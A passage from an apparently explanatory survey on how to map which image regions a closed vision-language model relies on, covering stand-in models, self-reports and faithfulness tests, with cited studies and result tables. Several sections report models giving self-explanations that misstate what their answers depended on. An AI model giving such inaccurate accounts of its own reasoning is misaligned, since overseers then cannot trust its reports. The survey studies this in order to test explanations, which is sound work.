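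In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with text. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. They recorded each model's log-odds of answering "true", log P(true) − log P(false), then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. They compared each pair of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

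| Comparison (median over pairs of models) | Agreement on answers | Agreement on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, removing sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| One model run locally, the other through an API | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All pairs, removing single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| All pairs, only questions whose correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| All pairs, only questions whose correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |

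Random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement about evidence. The last two rows show that much of the higher agreement on answers in the full set comes from both models separating the true statements from the false ones, which they can do without using the same sentences.

Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, as a stand-in for GPT-4o and checked whether both models depended most on the same sentence of the passage. On the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most heavily on one sentence, the two matched 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. For comparison, choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave a match 63% of the time on the same third. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the sentences would match.

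The stand-in was least useful for explaining mistakes. Within the same favourable third of questions, when one of the six API models was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, compared with 66–80% when both made the same mistake. A stand-in is therefore less reliable for investigating an error it doesn't share.

Agreement on answers may still help in choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs of models, those that agreed more on answers also tended to agree more on evidence, with a rank correlation of 0.94. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found no such consistent relationship when it used open models to explain the actions of AI agents. Some stand-ins that were worse at reproducing an action were better at identifying its sources. But that study compared only five configurations and judged them against sources that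 annotators had marked, so its result is weaker evidence of what the acting model used.

Reading attention weights from the stand-in doesn't solve the problem. In Chlenski and colleagues' tests, the open models' attention patterns were very similar (median r² of 0.90), but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how removing sentences shifted another model's answers. Attention predicted the size of the shifts, regardless of direction, somewhat better.

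### Two methods tested on text

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses an existing open model unchanged. GPT-4o mini answers a question once. RoPE-LIME then removes different sets of words from the prompt, and Qwen-8B computes how probable the same answer is each time. A LIME-style weighted sum turns the results into a score for each word. RoPE-LIME measures how close each altered prompt is to the original using Qwen's representation of the words and their positions.

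RoPE-LIME was compared with gSMILE, which has the closed model write a new answer for every altered prompt. Both methods used 60 altered prompts per question, so using the stand-in cut the requests to GPT-4o mini from about 60 per question to one. On 50 questions for which people had labelled the five most influential words, RoPE-LIME's overlap with the labels was 0.364 and gSMILE's was 0.248, where 1 would be a perfect match. RoPE-LIME's AUROC, the chance that a labelled word scores higher than an unlabelled one, was 0.563, against 0.431 for gSMILE. Guessing would give 0.5, so RoPE-LIME was only slightly better than chance by this measure.

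These scores measure plausibility. Of the two methods, only gSMILE tests how GPT-4o mini responds to altered prompts, and it did worse at matching human labels. Its rewritten answers may have added noise, as Picov and Goru argue, or GPT-4o mini may have relied on words that people didn't label. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't test RoPE-LIME's choices by removing those words and asking GPT-4o mini again.

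A second test used HotpotQA, a set of questions with labelled supporting sentences. For questions with 9 to 11 sentences to choose from, RoPE-LIME's overlap with the labels was 0.355, compared with 0.193 for removing one sentence at a time. The advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported the best of several settings for each group of questions.

The sentence-level method by Rezaee and colleagues instead trains a model to imitate the closed one. Its scoring model, which has 181 million parameters, assigns low "energy" to a response that fits the prompt well, so the method is called energy-based attribution.

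Training the imitator took 20,000 requests to the target model. A version of LIME that worked from written answers needed 1,000 requests per prompt, so it reached the same total after 20 prompts. For a prompt with 15 sentences, hiding each sentence 20 times and repeating the original 20 times takes only 320 requests, and this method would reach 20,000 after about 63 prompts. Training an imitator to explain a single answer therefore makes no sense.

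Unlike Picov and Goru, Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness on the target model itself. They had it write one new response from only the selected sentences and another from only the remaining ones, then measured how strongly each response supported the original statement. If the selection is faithful, the first response should support the statement much more strongly than the second.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
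|---|---|---|
| Energy-based imitator | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME from written answers | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The imitator comes close to LIME here, but not when the score is sentence-embedding similarity. On that measure, its difference for Llama was 0.023, compared with 0.301 for LIME. Rezaee and colleagues attribute LIME's advantage to overlap in wording. Both target models in this test were open models that the researchers treated as closed. For GPT-4o mini, they compared the imitator's selections with the judgments of other language models, which tests plausibility. They describe the method as observational, not causal, and each imitator as specific to its task.

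### What would have to be shown for images

Both methods were developed for text, and neither paper tests images. To justify using a stand-in for images, researchers would have to hide the same regions from both models, fill them in the same way, and show that the regions that most influence one model also most influence the other. The test should cover many kinds of questions and include wrong answers. The stand-in should also identify these regions better than simple guesses do, such as choosing the object nearest the centre of the photo.

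Images add another difficulty because the open model may shrink the photo more than the closed service does, so that only the closed model can read a small sign. If the closed model reasons before answering, the stand-in receives the final "Yes" without the hidden text that led to it.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* gives partial evidence about how similarly VLMs depend on images. It blurred the image region most relevant to each question and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed in six open models from three families. The change was close to zero for 40–97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. It then ranked the questions for each model by the size of the change and compared the rankings between models.

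The average rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families. Agreement was highest on POPE, which asks whether an object is present (0.55), and lower on MMVP (0.34) and HallusionBench (0.32), where many questions involve charts. If an open model barely responds to blurring the relevant region, another model is therefore somewhat more likely to respond weakly to the blurring too.

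That doesn't justify copying a map from one model to another. The study blurred one region per question, so it compares models on which questions depend on the image, not on which regions matter within a photo. In the street case, two models might respond equally to blurring the car but differently to blurring the sign. Also, none of the six models was closed.

The study also shows that an image encoder can register a detail that the language model does not use, which is a reason to be careful with maps from an encoder alone. On 83 images where blurring had little effect on one model's output, a simple classifier detected the blur from the encoder's output with 72–79% accuracy across the six models. The most likely next token changed for only 2–11% of the same images.

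### Drawing one model's map on another's picture

In *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) computed a heatmap with either CLIP, a model that matches images to text, or LLaVA. They used the heatmap to darken the less relevant parts of the photo, then gave the result to a second model with the original question. This method could easily be mistaken for evidence that stand-in maps are faithful.

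The second model's scores rose by an average of 1.94 points when that model was LLaVA, 1.38 for CogVLM, 1.76 for GPT-4V and 3.42 for Gemini. For at least three of these, the average uses whichever heatmap did better on each benchmark, which slightly overstates the method's benefit. The gains were uneven. The LLaVA heatmap raised GPT-4V's score by 11.6 points on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photos, but by only 0.1 on another benchmark. Heatmaps from smaller versions of CLIP lowered LLaVA's score on one benchmark by two points.

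Better answers show that the heatmap contained useful information about the question, but not what GPT-4V attended to before, because the heatmap changed the picture it received. If GPT-4V had been relying on the brake lights, and a heatmap centred on the stop sign led it to the right answer, the score would improve because the map differed from what GPT-4V had been using. Yu and colleagues describe using two different models as a kind of ensemble, in which one contributes knowledge to the other. *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reuses the technique and calls the first model the "heatmap VLM", which makes clear that the map comes from that model.

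### Checking the stand-in against the closed model

A stand-in is most useful for deciding which regions to test on the closed model. *Focus-LIME* (2026) does this for long texts, using a cheap model to discard the parts that seem irrelevant and spending the limited budget for the expensive model on the rest. The cheap model may discard something the expensive one relies on, so the test should also cover regions the stand-in ranked low.

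Before sending any requests, the user should have the stand-in answer the question itself. If it says "No" where the closed model said "Yes", its map shows what supports an answer it wouldn't have given. If the two agree, the user can take the stand-in's top two regions, say the stop sign and the white line, and send the closed model six versions of the photo:

- the original
- the sign hidden
- the line hidden
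- both hidden
- an unimportant area hidden, equal in size to the sign and line together
- every other object hidden, with the sign and line still visible

At 50 repeats each, this takes 300 requests, compared with 1,050 for hiding each of 20 regions in turn. If the closed model answers "Yes" to the original about 90% of the time, a difference of about 12 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

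If hiding the sign and line together lowers the rate to 40% while hiding the unimportant area leaves it near 90%, the closed model depends on the sign, the line or both. If the rate falls when the other objects are hidden, the stand-in may have missed something, although distribution shift could also explain the fall. If hiding the sign and line makes no difference, the user should discard the stand-in's map, even if it looks sensible.

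## Asking the model where it looked

The quickest way to get an attention map of a closed model is to ask it for one. After it answers "Yes" about the red car, the user can write "Which part of the photo did you use?" and may receive "the stop sign on the right". This self-report requires only text access, and the user doesn't have to mask anything, run a segmenter or find a stand-in model.

### Points, boxes and written reasons

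Self-reports come in several formats. Zhang had two open models report points, giving each place a short name and two coordinates between 0 and 1000. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), a project that trains VLMs to base their reasoning on the relevant parts of an image, had Gemini 3 Flash mark objects with boxes on the same scale. For a heatmap, the user can request about 20 weighted points and blur them into a continuous map. The simplest format is a written reason, which the user gets by asking the model why it gave its answer.

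The wording of the request determines what the reply is about. *Faithful-MR1* gives Gemini the correct answer and requests boxes around the objects needed to verify it. The boxes therefore relate to that answer even if Gemini would have given a different one. Zhang asks the model which places it "would examine". Neither asks the model which region it used for an answer it has already given.

A self-report takes one extra request, or none if the user asks for it along with the answer. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) needed an average of 47 requests per image to find influential regions by repainting objects and checking how two models' answers changed. The researchers also had three other models draw boxes around the region relevant to each question. They compared both the influential regions and the boxes with regions that people had marked for 50 questions, dividing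 the area that two regions share by the area they cover together. The repainting method scored 0.74 and the boxes from Qwen3-VL 235B scored 0.38.

Some of that gap comes from the shapes, since a rectangle around a bicycle includes a lot of road. The 50 questions were also ones for which the repainting method had found a region. Because people supplied the reference, the comparison measures plausibility. To test the boxes for faithfulness, Jojic and colleagues would have had to repaint the area inside each box and check whether the model that drew it changed its answer.

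When asked where it looked, a model can also name the right object but give the wrong location. *MagiC* (2025) gave 15 models images with numbered boxes and examined 100 cases of failed reasoning. The models often identified the detail they needed but assigned it to an unrelated box. It is therefore safer to ask for both a name and a location, and to discard the report if the two don't match.

### Why a self-report is another output

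The model writes a self-report as it writes everything else, one token at a time. If a is the answer and e the explanation, the model draws

e ~ P(e | I, Q, a)

The image, the question and the answer all affect this probability, but the model doesn't look up a record of its attention weights. Since "Yes" is already in the conversation, a likely continuation is a common reason for a car to stop. The model would probably cite the stop sign even if the brake lights had led to its answer.

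The report could still carry some information about how the model reached its answer, because a transformer can draw on vectors it computed earlier in the conversation. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests this kind of access by adding the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asking what the model notices. Some models often detected that something had been added but couldn't name it, or gave the wrong source for it, such as the image. When the researchers added a concept at the image tokens in layers 5 to 21, the model reported seeing it, but it didn't when they added the concept in layers 29 or 37. These changes are artificial, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary answers, but the results show that a model can hold information and misreport where it came from.

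Statements about looking are also unreliable when they appear in a model's reasoning. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let open models reason about an image, then swapped it for a similar image with a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model answered 88.8% of questions correctly when given only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap, mostly continuing as if the first image were still there. Its attention to the image rose only slightly after the added sentence.

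When the user gave the same instruction to look again in a new message, accuracy recovered to 85.4% and attention to the image rose much more. Asking for an explanation in a follow-up message may likewise cause the model to use the image again, which would make its description of the photo more accurate without making it a better explanation of the first answer.

A written reason can also be wrong about the image. In one example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a model said a photo showed noon, citing a clock and the shadows, but the correct answer was afternoon. To catch such errors, the paper uses GPT-4o to turn each explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details and answer them from the image. It multiplies the share of "yes" answers by a second score for how strongly the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. When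 people couldn't see the image, showing them the combined score made them 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the model was right.

This check finds false details, but it doesn't show whether a true detail influenced the answer. For example, "There is a stop sign on the right" would pass if the sign were there, even if it had no effect on the answer.

### A map of where people would look

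Wang and Vallejo's gaze study shows how easily a prompted map can be mistaken for a measurement of attention. Ten students wore eye-tracking glasses while viewing 33 images of streets, corridors, public spaces and green areas for ten seconds each. To keep the students from deliberately searching for hazards, the researchers told them they would later pick the images they liked most and least. The researchers then averaged the ten gaze maps for each image.

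For the model's side of the comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o each image and asked it to predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing. The model had to return 20 to 25 points, each with a weight between 0.1 and 1. They told it to reserve the highest weights for faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text, and to apply a mild bias towards the centre. They then drew each point as a disc with a 40-pixel radius and blurred the result.

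They repeated this with three other closed models. In the table, AUC is the chance that a pixel people looked at has a higher value on the model's map than one they didn't look at. A lower KL divergence means a closer match.

| Model | AUC | Correlation with human map | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.77 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.84 | 0.57 | 2.75 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.82 | 0.51 | 2.02 |
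| Claude | 0.78 | 0.43 | 2.35 |

These results concern predictions of where people look. The prompt doesn't ask about the scene, so there is no answer for the map to explain. If GPT-4o puts a heavy weight on a pedestrian, it has predicted that people would look there, but the same pedestrian might not affect its answer when it is asked whether a car has to stop.

Wang and Vallejo compare the AUC with 0.5, the value expected by chance. People tend to look near the middle of a picture, so a blurred spot in the centre of every image would probably beat 0.5 without any model. The paper doesn't report how well such a map would do. Since the prompt asks for a centre bias, some of the 0.81 may come from the model following that instruction.

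Wang and Vallejo's prompt told GPT-4o to give hazards the highest weights, so a map that emphasises hazards may only reflect the instructions. This also weakens their suggestion that GPT-4o may have picked up the human tendency to notice threats. To test that idea, they could remove hazards from the prompt's list and compare maps of matched scenes with and without a hazard.

The maps may be useful to someone who wants a cheap prediction of where people will look, for example when placing a warning sign.

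### Prompted points and attention weights

Zhang's study of visual search lets us examine more closely what prompted maps represent, because it used open models and also mapped their attention weights. The table gives each map's average correlation with human gaze when people and models had the same task.

| Task | Qwen3-VL points | Qwen3-VL weights | Gemma 4 points | Gemma 4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
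| Search, target in the image | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Search, target not in the image | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Free viewing, same images as row 1 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Free viewing, same images as row 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Zhang doesn't report how well a model's two maps match each other. They can't be identical, because identical maps would match human gaze equally well. Beyond that, the published numbers leave the question almost entirely open. If the points have a correlation of p with human gaze and the weights have a correlation of w, the correlation between points and weights can lie anywhere in the range

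pw ± √((1 − p²)(1 − w²))

When Qwen3-VL searches for a visible target, p averages 0.73 and w averages 0.53. If a typical image has these values, the range is −0.19 to 0.97, so the two maps could be nearly the same or have nothing in common.

The points and the weights both change with the task, and in the same direction. With the search prompt, both matched human search better than human free viewing, and the reverse was true with the free-viewing prompt. This is some evidence that the model's written answer is related to its weights.

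However, Zhang chose the layers whose weight maps best matched human gaze on 54 pilot images, and other layers would give different maps. The two kinds of map also come from different stages. Zhang read the weights at the word naming the search target, while the model was processing the prompt. The points come from 20 responses that Qwen3-VL wrote after reasoning about the scene.

That reasoning is more direct grounds for doubting that the points record a search. When the target was missing, Qwen3-VL often concluded that it was absent before listing places where it might plausibly be. In Zhang's example, the model had to look for a bottle in a photo of a buffet. It wrote that there were no bottles, then proposed checking behind the plates because bottles are often near serving areas. Its points resembled human search because the model had learned where bottles usually are, but their order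 hardly matched the order in which people looked.

A closer match with human gaze doesn't show which of the two maps is more faithful. In Christian and colleagues' study, the two captioning models that matched human gaze best had attention maps that barely changed between a social description and a general one. With an open model, a researcher could better test Zhang's maps by hiding the top regions of the points map and the weights map in turn, and comparing the effects on the model's answer.

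### Predicting the effect of a missing input

A self-report is easier to test when it predicts something the model will do. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten VLMs (eight open models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) part of the information for a question. Each model answered, stated the answer it would give with the missing part, and said whether it already had enough information. The researchers then supplied the missing part and compared the new answer with both statements.

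The models performed four tasks. In one, they listed a film's genres from its plot summary, its poster or both. In two mathematical tasks, they decided whether a function was even or odd and found the greatest possible flow through a network, with each problem presented both as text and as a picture. The last task divided six camera views from a car into two sets of three. Ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input make 80 settings.

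The actual rate of change was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of the 80. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers. The last column of the table shows how often the eight open models changed their answers to the same input when the prompt also asked for the self-report, rather than only for an answer.

| Task | Predicted to change (median) | Actually changed (median) | Changed by the prompt alone (median) |
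|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Even or odd functions | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Network flow | 0% | 34.4% | 17.4% |
| Driving cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% | 19.0% |

The film result looks large partly because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. When Javadov and colleagues counted mostly overlapping genre lists as the same, the median fell from 70.1% to 62.9%, still far above the prediction.

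The last column shows a bigger problem for interpreting the gap. Asking for a self-report changed the open models' film answers more often than not, even with the same film information. Some of the changes after restoring a poster or a plot summary may therefore come from instability rather than from what the new input showed. To check whether the switch between prompts explained the gap, Javadov and colleagues compared only answers to plain prompts. For the open models, 60.6% of the film answers still changed, against a prediction of 8.8%. The self-report request therefore can't fully explain the gap, but as they acknowledge, this comparison can't separate the effect of the restored information from sensitivity to any change in input.

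Either way, the models were poor at predicting their own answers. If the poster mattered more than the model reported, the self-report left out a real influence. But if almost any edit would have changed the model's answer, an attention map made by hiding regions would also be unreliable for that question.

The prompt's wording strongly affected the predictions. The standard prompt stated that the models were expected to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that sentence for two open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the median predicted rate of change for film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The actual rate for these two models was 68.8%.

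They tried four alternative wordings across all four tasks, for 64 settings. The models underestimated the change in 52, were exactly right in 8 and overestimated it in 4. They therefore tended to predict too little change across wordings, though the size of the error depended on the wording. A user who gets one self-report from one prompt can't tell how much of it comes from the wording.

The models' statements that they needed more information were more reliable than their statements that they had enough. When a model's output stated that its information was insufficient, restoring the missing part changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of film cases and 100% of driving cases. But the models gave this warning for only 13.9% of the film answers that later changed, and for 58.6% of the driving answers that did.

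The models also explained answers they had given with all inputs available. For films, their explanations implied that the text alone would have led to the same answer, and the poster alone would not, in 48.8% of cases, but tests showed this in only 25.5%. The explanations implied that neither would have been enough alone in 14.3% of cases, compared with 38.0% in the tests. They therefore overstated how often the answers depended on one input.

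The driving task labels which set of cameras contains the evidence. When a model's account pointed to one set, it was the labelled one 97.3% of the time. When the researchers instead identified the decisive set by which one reproduced the model's answer, the figure was 86.9%. The self-reports were therefore better at locating the evidence than at describing what the models depended on, as one would expect if the explanations were plausible but not entirely faithful.

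Javadov and colleagues withheld whole inputs, so their percentages don't apply directly to a single stop sign. The main results also come from models with reasoning turned off. Two small Gemma models showed the same gap with reasoning on, but the researchers didn't test the closed models that way.

### Editing the image to test a written reason

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, use the model's explanation to decide what to change in the image. Their procedure has four steps:

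1. The VLM answers a question and then explains its answer, citing the most important visual feature.
2. A language model extracts the cited feature and writes an instruction for changing it.
3. An image generator edits the photo, with orders to leave everything else alone.
4. The VLM answers and explains again, and a language model judges the new response.

The judge gives one point if the new answer is consistent with the edit and one if the new explanation reflects it. The score is the product of the two, so it is 1 only when both are true. In the street case, the editor might replace the stop sign with a speed-limit sign. A model that then answered "No" and stopped mentioning a stop sign would score 1.

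Ding and colleagues tested five VLMs on 120 questions about photos that also required general knowledge.

| Model | Answer consistent with edit | Explanation reflects edit | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

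Gemini's explanations passed most often but still fell a third short of the maximum score. That shortfall is an imprecise measure of unfaithfulness. If a pedestrian is also in front of the car, the model may have relied on both the pedestrian and the sign. "Yes" is still a sensible answer after the sign is gone because the pedestrian is still there, and the judge has to decide whether it is consistent.

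High scores are also ambiguous. The edits are meant to change the right answer or explanation, so a model can score well by describing the new image correctly. Gemini may have come first because it is better at recognizing what is in an image, whether or not its original explanations were more faithful. It would help to also edit something the explanation didn't mention and check that the answer stays the same, but the score includes no such control.

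The result also depends on the language model that extracts the features and acts as judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro filled this role and 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did. Changing the image editor moved the score by only 0.02 to 0.03. Because the same language model writes the edits and judges the responses, the experiment doesn't show which of the two jobs caused the difference.

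### Objects the answer leaves out

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) gives a reason not to conclude that a model failed to see a pedestrian just because it never mentions one. The study adapts a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

Shin made 48 test images from 12 chest images by adding a yellow star or a translucent disc on the left or the right. Shin then gave each image to four models with two prompts, one to count the pairs of ribs and one to describe everything visible, including anything unexpected. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs, but reported it in nearly all of its descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star in 54% of its counting answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50%.

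The open description shows that the model could report the star in that image. Some of those reports may have been guesses, since GPT-4o also claimed to see an artificial object in 36% of its descriptions of images that had none. Shin took these false alarms into account and still found that all four models could tell the two kinds of image apart. The test set had flaws, including two images that weren't X-rays and two duplicated scenes, but removing them didn't change the direction of the results.

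GPT-4o may have left out the stars because it was only asked to count ribs. What a model mentions depends on what the user seems to want, so its self-report can omit things that affected its answer. If it lists only a stop sign, for example, a pedestrian in the same image may still have had an influence.

GPT-4o's ability to report the star when asked also doesn't mean that the star affected its rib count. Shin recorded whether the models mentioned the object, but testing its influence would require comparing the rib counts with and without it.

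### Evidence that explanations help

The strongest case for self-reports comes from prediction tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's decision about a patient who differs in one or two details. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

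If A is the accuracy of the predictions, the gain is

gain = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they correct 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%.

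Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, so a further test replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models' explanations draw on some information about their own decisions that other models don't have. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't reason before answering, so access to written reasoning can't be the only source of the advantage.

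For the GPT-5 models, self-explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and explanations from other model families gave 31.7%. A model given only the case and the answer therefore provided nearly 90% of the benefit. Self-reports may be useful mostly because they draw on general knowledge about what would justify an answer.

Averages also hide some bad explanations. Depending on the model that gave them, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong conclusion. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

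These findings are compatible with those of Javadov and colleagues, because an explanation can help someone guess a model's next decision even if the model underestimates how often a new input will change its answer. But Mayne and colleagues used written descriptions of data such as age and blood pressure, so their results don't show that a VLM can identify which part of a photo it used.

### Turning a self-report into a test

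A self-report is best treated as a hypothesis about which regions matter and tested by altering the image. The user should collect the original answers before asking for any explanation, because asking can change them. The next step is to ask the model for a prediction that the test could contradict, with a question such as "What would you answer if the stop sign weren't there?"

The user then hides the sign and asks the original question in a new conversation, so the earlier explanation can't influence the reply. As with any altered image, the test needs repeats and a control copy, which here should hide something of similar size that the explanation didn't mention.

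Suppose the model predicts that it would answer "No" if the sign were hidden, but it still answers "Yes" as often as before when the user hides the sign. The prediction was wrong, but the sign may still have mattered together with the white line, so the user should hide both before ruling out the sign. If hiding the brake lights, which the model didn't mention, cuts the rate of "Yes" from 90% to 50%, and covering an equal area of empty road doesn't, the self-report omitted something the model relied on. The user should trust such a test over the self-report when the two conflict.

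## Testing whether a map is faithful

Masking, stand-in models and self-reports can all produce a convincing map, but the user still has to decide whether to trust it. The user can test what the map implies, since it can't be compared directly with the closed model's decision process. If the map highlights a stop sign, hiding the sign should change the answer more than hiding something else, and a second run should highlight the sign again. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a map that fails one doesn't need further testing.

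### Checking that the answer depends on the image

The first test, which doesn't use the map, is to replace the photo with a plain grey image of the same size and ask the question again. If the model answers "Yes" as often as before, the photo had little influence on the answer, and the map will mostly show noise.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) used this control on six closed models. Each picture showed overlapping shapes, and the question was whether one named shape was in front of or behind another. Every picture had a twin in which the two shapes swapped places, which reversed the correct answer. The models described the image, reasoned and answered in separate runs with the real picture, a uniform grey image and the twin.

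The table covers 150 prompts from a set made deliberately hard with thin overlaps, low contrast and blur. The twin effect is the share of answers that are correct for the real picture minus the share that still give that answer when the model receives the twin.

| Model | Correct on the real picture | Grey image: reply states that the shapes are absent | Twin effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.7% | 100% | 72.7 points |
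| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 100% | 90.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 90.7% | 95.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 80.0% | 100% | 58.0 points |
| HY4 | 72.7% | 100% | 44.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.3% | 99.3% | 21.3 points |

On the grey image, five of the models always answered "No". For half the prompts, "No" was also the correct answer for the real picture, so comparing only final answers would suggest that those answers didn't depend on the image. The full replies show that the models answered "No" because there was nothing to see. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes described faint shapes on the grey image and based its answer on them. It did this in 40 of 300 replies across the hard set and a second, easier set, and named the right shape in 19 of the 40, about as often as expected by chance.

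A twin is therefore a better control than a blank image when the user can make one. In the street case, it would be an edited copy of the photo in which the car does not have to stop. If the model's answer changes from "Yes" to "No", the image affects the answer, and a map can help explain how. DeepSeek had a small twin effect on the hard set, which means its answers barely depended on the picture. Any one of those answers was probably a guess, so a map of it would explain little.

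Each version of the image needs a new conversation. Otherwise, the model may answer from its description of the earlier image, and a user could wrongly conclude that the image never mattered. Zhang gave the closed models their own earlier description of the real picture, without its conclusion, and then asked for the answer while showing them the twin. Claude, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini still followed the new image, with twin effects of 74 to 92 points on the hard set. The other three answered from the old text, and their effects fell to between 1.3 and 4.1 points. Those three had reasoning turned off, so the difference may be due more to that setting than to the models.

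### Repeating the map

If the answer does depend on the image, the next step is to make the map again with new requests and, for methods that use random masks, new masks. The two maps should agree on the top regions. Agreement over the full ranking matters less. If 13 of 16 regions have no influence, their order will be random in each map, which will lower the correlation between the maps even if the top three regions never change.

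Two runs can agree by chance. If each picked three of 16 regions at random, they would share 0.56 regions on average, and two or more about 7% of the time. Matching top-three regions are therefore good evidence of stability, but a single shared region is not.

Another check needs no new requests because it reuses the replies the user has already saved. The user draws a new set of replies at random from the saved ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the map. After doing this a thousand times, the user can report, for example, that the sign came first in 92% of the maps. This check can't detect a change in the service from one day to the next.

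A faithful map has to be stable, but stability alone is weak evidence that a map is faithful. A map that always highlights the middle of the photo is perfectly stable, and so is one that highlights a region only because the mask covering it looks like an object.

### Comparing the map with simpler ones

The map should also do better than simple baseline maps, such as ones that pick a random region, the region nearest the centre or the largest region. To compare them, the user hides the top region of each map in turn and measures how far the rate of "Yes" falls. The central map can be hard to beat, since it found the target in 37.5% of Goldshmidt's photos. Hiding the largest region damages more of the picture, which gives that map an unfair advantage, so the user should also test it by hiding a piece of the region no bigger than the sign.

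A randomly chosen region may cover evidence the model needs. *AnswerMap* (2026), which presents a new mapping method, greyed out a random eighth of each photo and found that 8.2% of correct answers to questions about text in photos changed. When the random regions avoided everything that any of the tested maps had highlighted, only 3.3% changed, so most of the changes in the first test probably occurred because the regions covered evidence. Random regions are suitable for testing whether a map beats guessing, but a region that no map highlights is better for measuring how much the edit itself disturbs the model.

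The user can also run the mapping method on a blank image. If the map still has a bright centre, the method is producing it. *AnswerMap* ran this test and measured how often each map gave the place the model pointed to a higher value than a random place. Maps of the real images scored about 0.82, and maps of blank images scored exactly 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Maps of unrelated images scored between 0.475 and 0.494.

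### Deletion and insertion

So far the user has tested only the top of the ranking. The deletion and insertion tests cover more of it. The user orders the regions from most to least important and measures the answer score f at several points:

deletion(k) = f(photo with the top k regions hidden)

insertion(k) = f(photo with only the top k regions visible)

For a good map, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early, so the area under the curve, or its average height, is low for deletion and high for insertion.

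Recent work on open VLMs uses the log-probability of the model's original answer as f. *GLIMPSE* rescales it so that the untouched image scores 1 and a fully blurred image scores 0, then measures both curves up to 5%, 15% and 30% of the image. According to the paper, stopping early isolates the influence of the top-ranked regions, where maps from different methods differ most. *Saliency-R1* (2026) measures at the same three points but starts from a blank canvas, which retains less information than a blurred image.

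With text-only access, f can be the share of repeated requests that give the original answer. That share doesn't start at 100% if the model varies on the untouched photo, and it may not fall to zero on a blank one. Rescaling solves both problems:

rescaled share = (share now − share on blank image) / (share on original − share on blank image)

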